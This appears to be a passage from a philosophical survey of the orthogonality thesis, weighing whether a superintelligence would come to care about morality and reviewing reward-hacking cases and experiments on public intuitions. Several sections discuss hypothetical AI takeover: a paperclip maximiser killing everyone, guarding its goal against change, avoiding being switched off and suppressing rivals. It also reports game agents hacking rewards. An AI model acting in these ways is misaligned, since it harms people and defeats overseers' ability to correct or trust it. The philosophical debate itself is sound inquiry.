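Dung argues that even the strongest internalism wouldn't help. Suppose that, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. Now imagine a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives wise advice, but feels no inclination to behave morally. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. (Psychopaths may be real examples, and Roskies would add her patients with brain damage.) They say only that the professor isn't really making moral judgements. She may be using "ought" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call an obligation, or she may lack the concept.

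Strong internalism doesn't rule out a superintelligence that tells us killing is wrong and then turns us all into paperclips. It implies that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting."

Dung is right that internalism alone can't make a machine moral. But Häggström's argument also assumes that the machine would know the moral truths, and knowing something normally requires believing it. If the machine doesn't really judge that killing is wrong, it presumably doesn't believe it either, so there is a moral truth it doesn't know. Anyone who accepts Dung's reply along with moral realism and strong internalism therefore has to give up the second premise, at least for some extremely intelligent machines.

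How much this matters depends on what the machine is missing. A theatrical agent might always be able to predict which jokes will make an audience laugh, and explain why, without ever having been amused by anything. You could say he doesn't know that the jokes are funny, only that other people find them funny, but that ignorance would make no difference to his work. If the machine lacks moral beliefs only because it isn't motivated, its ignorance is of the same kind. It would make no other mistake about killing, and more intelligence wouldn't supply the missing motivation.

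McDowell thinks a kind person sees something that an unkind person doesn't, and that her motivation follows from what she sees. On his view, the machine fails to see a real feature of the world, and it is fair to ask how it could miss this while noticing everything else. But McDowell would still have to show that missing it would make the machine worse at prediction and planning. If it wouldn't, we could stop calling the machine a superintelligence, since it doesn't exceed us in moral knowledge, but it would be just as dangerous.

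### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could end the human species as follows.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

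They think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence like people's, but much greater. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

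They also argue that we can't repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If we mean general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for ethical reasons, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that there are better things to do. A mind that greatly exceeds ours should be able to do this too.

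Suppose instead that we mean instrumental intelligence. Programs already play chess far better than any human, and they don't threaten anyone, because they know nothing about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to step back from the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to take a wider view as typical of general intelligence. An adult may use the same ability when she decides it would be nicer to let a small child win at chess. Müller and Cannon argue that a program able to work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning should also be able to ask whether winning is that important, and they don't see why its thinking would stop short of that question.

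They conclude that there is not yet a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, though they allow that they may have missed one. They also think that a merely instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Häggström's answer

Häggström replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He accepts that a superintelligent game-player could consider any thought that we can, including the thought that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, but it could do so without accepting that thought. We can all consider the thought that the moon is made of green cheese, for example, and greater intelligence makes us less likely to believe it. If the program's only goal is to win at Go, then "better" for it means something like "leading to more wins", and keeping promises is not better in that sense.

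Like Bostrom, he thinks a paperclip maximiser would nearly always keep its goal. If it wondered whether to protect ecosystems instead, it could compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to. (An exception is if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximiser became a conservationist, and promised to look after a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. Then the maximiser would change its goal for the sake of paperclips.)

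The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow standard and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, rather than maximising paperclips. This comes close to making it true by definition that reflection never changes a final goal, and Häggström later admitted that his answer was somewhat circular. The answer assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which someone who believes in motivating moral truths would deny.

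His claim about the word "better" also seems wrong. A superintelligent Go program would surely understand what we mean when we say that breaking promises is bad, and would know that we aren't talking about Go. But Häggström has a stronger reply that doesn't depend on this. If "wrong" refers to something independent of the program's goal, such as causing suffering or breaking the Ten Commandments, the program could discover that killing everyone is wrong and still have no motivation to refrain from it.

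Smith found it hard to see how someone could agree that an option is desirable and yet be unmoved by it, because deliberation is supposed to be about what is desirable. That is plausible for people, who often deliberate about what is worth doing, but the Go program has only ever searched for winning moves. Müller and Cannon can't assume that considering the means to an end more broadly leads to asking whether the end is worthwhile, even if people often do both.

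Müller and Cannon discuss the suggestion that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation. They ask whether that is possible, and whether a superintelligence with no motivation at all could still be dangerous. The second question is a distraction, because the paperclip maximiser has plenty of motivation and lacks only the moral kind.

Dung answers them much as Häggström does. The orthogonality thesis allows that a superintelligence could be the best moral philosopher in the world and still not care about its conclusions. He also considers the objection that people do change their final goals. He replies first that our final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This isn't convincing, because people also care about friends, causes and chess for their own sake, and they sometimes stop caring about them. His second reply is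 that machines may differ from us, because training may fix their final goals separately from their ability to reason, though whether it does depends on how people train them.

### Whether a mind can learn everything except morality

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, examines how machines could become sensitive to ethical concerns, meaning that they could reliably detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. He suggests that there may be "a root connection" between developing this capacity and developing the capacity to respond appropriately to evidence. If so, it might be hard to remove a very intelligent system's moral sensitivity without seriously damaging the rest of its intelligence. According to Dung, Railton's evidence includes the finding that psychopaths have cognitive deficits beyond their lack of moral concern.

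In a short summary of his paper, Dung gives another example, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that might support a connection. Very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception, but most leading researchers left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler. This is weak evidence that intelligence brings moral insight, because Einstein and many of the others who left were Jewish and didn't need unusual insight to see what was wrong with Nazism.

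Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so he doesn't contradict Bostrom. But if he is right, an immoral superintelligence may be unlikely, which would weaken the case for worrying about one. Dung replies that Railton's evidence concerns moral abilities, while the orthogonality thesis concerns goals. A machine whose only final goal is paperclips could learn all about morality and still have no reason, by its own standards, to act morally.

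The reply works if Railton means only that intelligent systems will understand morality. But "responding appropriately" to someone's pain would normally include trying to help, not just noticing that other people would think you should. Railton may therefore mean that a system that learns to understand the world well will come to care about some of the things in it. This would be a claim about how goals develop, and Dung can't answer it by pointing out that goals and abilities are different. Dung says that to undermine the thesis, critics need to show that some abilities require particular goals, or that nobody could learn them without those goals. Railton's hypothesis might show this, but for now the evidence is mostly about humans, who may have developed moral concern and other abilities together for reasons that don't apply to machines.

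### Whether a greater mind would see through Future-Tuesday-Indifference

Some moral realists in online debates about AI think Parfit's man would care equally about pain on every day if he were fully rational, because he would recognise that the day makes no difference to how bad pain is. They make the bolder prediction that a mind millions of times more intelligent than any human would surely recognise this too, and would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. Such a mind would need mathematics to take over the world, and these realists think that if it could discover truths about numbers, which nobody can see or touch, it could also discover truths about value.

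Some critics of the orthogonality thesis argue that our ability to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser is weak evidence for the thesis. They point out that we can also imagine someone who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which he rejects, but nobody would expect a mind far greater than ours to make that mistake.

The comparison with someone who rejects evolution is less helpful than it looks. That person has to explain away fossils and much other evidence, which becomes harder the better he reasons. The steady man has no false beliefs to defend, and his preferences are consistent. If reasoning improves our views by removing mistakes and inconsistencies, he has nothing to correct, however intelligent he becomes.

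The realists can say that reasoning does more than this and sometimes lets us grasp a new truth directly. But there is a truth here to grasp only if Parfit, rather than Street, is right about reasons, so the prediction depends on their dispute and can't be used to settle it. The prediction also assumes that a mind that grasped the truth would start to care about it, which the Humean theory of motivation denies if that theory holds for minds of every kind.

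### What is possible and what is likely

The argument about evolution makes one good point, which is that being able to imagine a kind of mind doesn't show that we should expect to meet one. Bostrom's thesis is only that nearly all combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI defend this modest claim but then rely on a much stronger one, that we should expect almost no relationship between a system's intelligence and its motives. This makes hostile AI seem more likely than the arguments show.

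Häggström describes a way of thinking about the middle ground that Armstrong suggested to him. Suppose a machine's goal shifts as the machine becomes more intelligent, and eventually settles. On the orthogonality thesis, the goal could settle almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, it can settle in only one place. But there might instead be a moderate number of stable goals, each of which attracts machines that start near it. Designers would then need to find out which stable goals are good and start their machine close to one of those.

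Several recent critics accept that minds with strange goals are possible but question how likely they are. The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality. It disputes the idea that a machine that keeps improving itself would hold on to a trivial goal it happened to acquire in training. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, it argues that in a competitive world, agents that value intelligence and keeping their options open would tend to beat agents that don't.

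One reason it gives is that maintaining a trivial goal takes resources. "Paperclip" is a rough, everyday idea, so a machine would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to resist changes to itself that would make it more effective but less devoted to paperclips. A rival without this burden would have an advantage. The essay also points to human beings, whose evolved drives for food, sex and status have somehow led to category theory and Antarctic expeditions.

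The obvious reply is that a clever paperclip maximiser would also pursue intelligence and resources, as means to more paperclips, and would look much like its rivals until it had beaten them. Deciding what counts as a paperclip seems to need little effort from a mind that can outwit everyone else. The essay answers that selection favours whatever survives many changes and surprises, and that valuing intelligence for its own sake survives them better. That might be true over a very long competition, but if one machine got far enough ahead to suppress its rivals, the selection pressure would mostly disappear. The essay calls this the real crux, and replies that staying in control would require constant thought. That is true, but a machine could also do that thinking in order to make more paperclips.

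If the essay is right, a machine that cared only about becoming more intelligent could still be completely indifferent to whether we survive, as the essay admits.

### Evidence from AI systems

Dung offers some evidence that goals and abilities can vary independently in practice. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get as much as it can of a reward, which is a score whose rules its designers set. The same methods will make a program good at earning almost any reward, provided that it doesn't earn the reward too rarely. The cases Dung cites date from 2016 to 2022. Many come from video games, in which programs often find unintended ways to collect points, such as moving in circles indefinitely. Researchers call this reward hacking. These programs can be superhuman at collecting points while doing something that serves no useful purpose.

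This is good evidence that skill at a game doesn't bring an understanding of what the game is for. Its implications for a mind with a broad understanding of the world are less clear. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of real problems whatever its reward. If it couldn't, intelligence of that sort would limit a system's goals. A program that moves in circles has also never had to learn what anyone wants. And the reward is the program's goal only in Dung's modest sense, in which having a goal means showing a certain pattern of behaviour.

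*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* accepts that reward hacking is a real problem, but argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. These systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they absorb human values along with human knowledge. The paper argues that they need these values to be intelligent. Any realistic decision has more possible consequences than a computer could ever check, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Someone buying a kettle could consider its price, safety, looks, effect on the environment and endless other things. People cope because their values tell them what to pay attention to. On this view, a machine with only a formula for counting paperclips would never finish its calculations.

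The paper may be right that an intelligent agent needs some sense of what is relevant, but the agent needn't get this from human morality. A fox looking for rabbits ignores most of what is around it, and a machine that wanted paperclips could learn to ignore whatever didn't bear on paperclips. Human writing is full of both cruelty and kindness, and a system that learns from it could learn to predict both. The paper concludes that the real challenge is to make sure that language models apply the ethical values they have learned, so it doesn't assume that a model will act well just because it has learned good values.

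In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett note growing evidence that, among the AI systems companies have released, the more capable ones tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to extensive testing and expensive safety training, in which people reward a model for responses they approve of. They say that a highly capable model without such training doesn't show the same agreement. If they are right, the correlation reflects the designers' efforts, and we shouldn't expect it to continue if companies spend less on safety.

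### What people expect of intelligent machines

Myers and Everett mainly wanted to know whether ordinary people expect intelligent machines to be moral. They ran nine preregistered experiments with about 3,900 participants. In one, 695 people in the UK read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had run tests and found extremely high intelligence, and others that the experts had found very low intelligence. Another group read about high or low morality instead. Participants then rated Tom or OmegaAI on scales from 1 to 7, and they rated the intelligent versions as more moral than the unintelligent ones.

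In a second experiment, 739 people read about a man named Tom or an AI called OmegaAI that started out with very little intelligence (or morality) and then suddenly improved. Tom improved by taking a new pill, and OmegaAI through a breakthrough in machine learning. When their intelligence improved, ratings of Tom's morality rose by about 0.2 points, but ratings of OmegaAI's morality rose by about 1.1.

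These results would be reasonable if participants took "moral" to mean "knows what is right", since we might expect an intelligent machine to know more about this. So in later experiments Myers and Everett separated moral competence, such as understanding moral norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harming them. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

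Participants still expected more intelligence to bring better motives. In an experiment with 362 people, the improvement raised ratings of moral competence by roughly 2.5 points for both Tom and OmegaAI, and ratings of moral motivation by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Trust in OmegaAI rose by about 2 points, while trust in Tom hardly changed. In the last experiment, 365 people used a slider to show how much the improvement would change each quality. They expected it to make both Tom and OmegaAI more motivated to be moral and more trustworthy, but also more dangerous.

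One of the three questions about motivation asked how fair Tom or OmegaAI was, including whether he or it was motivated to be unbiased and impartial. Some participants may have been thinking of accuracy, which does go with intelligence. Some may have assumed that engineers who made a machine more intelligent would also make it safer. These possibilities make it harder to tell how many participants thought that intelligence produces good motives.

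Myers and Everett call the inference from intelligence to good motives a "moral illusion" of intelligence. They think it is a mistake whether or not the orthogonality thesis is true, because safety training gets a system to behave as if it cares about people, which isn't the same as caring. They accept that public opinion doesn't settle whether the thesis is true. Their experiments are a reason to be careful with the intuition that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that paperclips don't matter, because people seem to infer good motives from intelligence even when they have just been told that "intelligence" means only being good at getting what you want.
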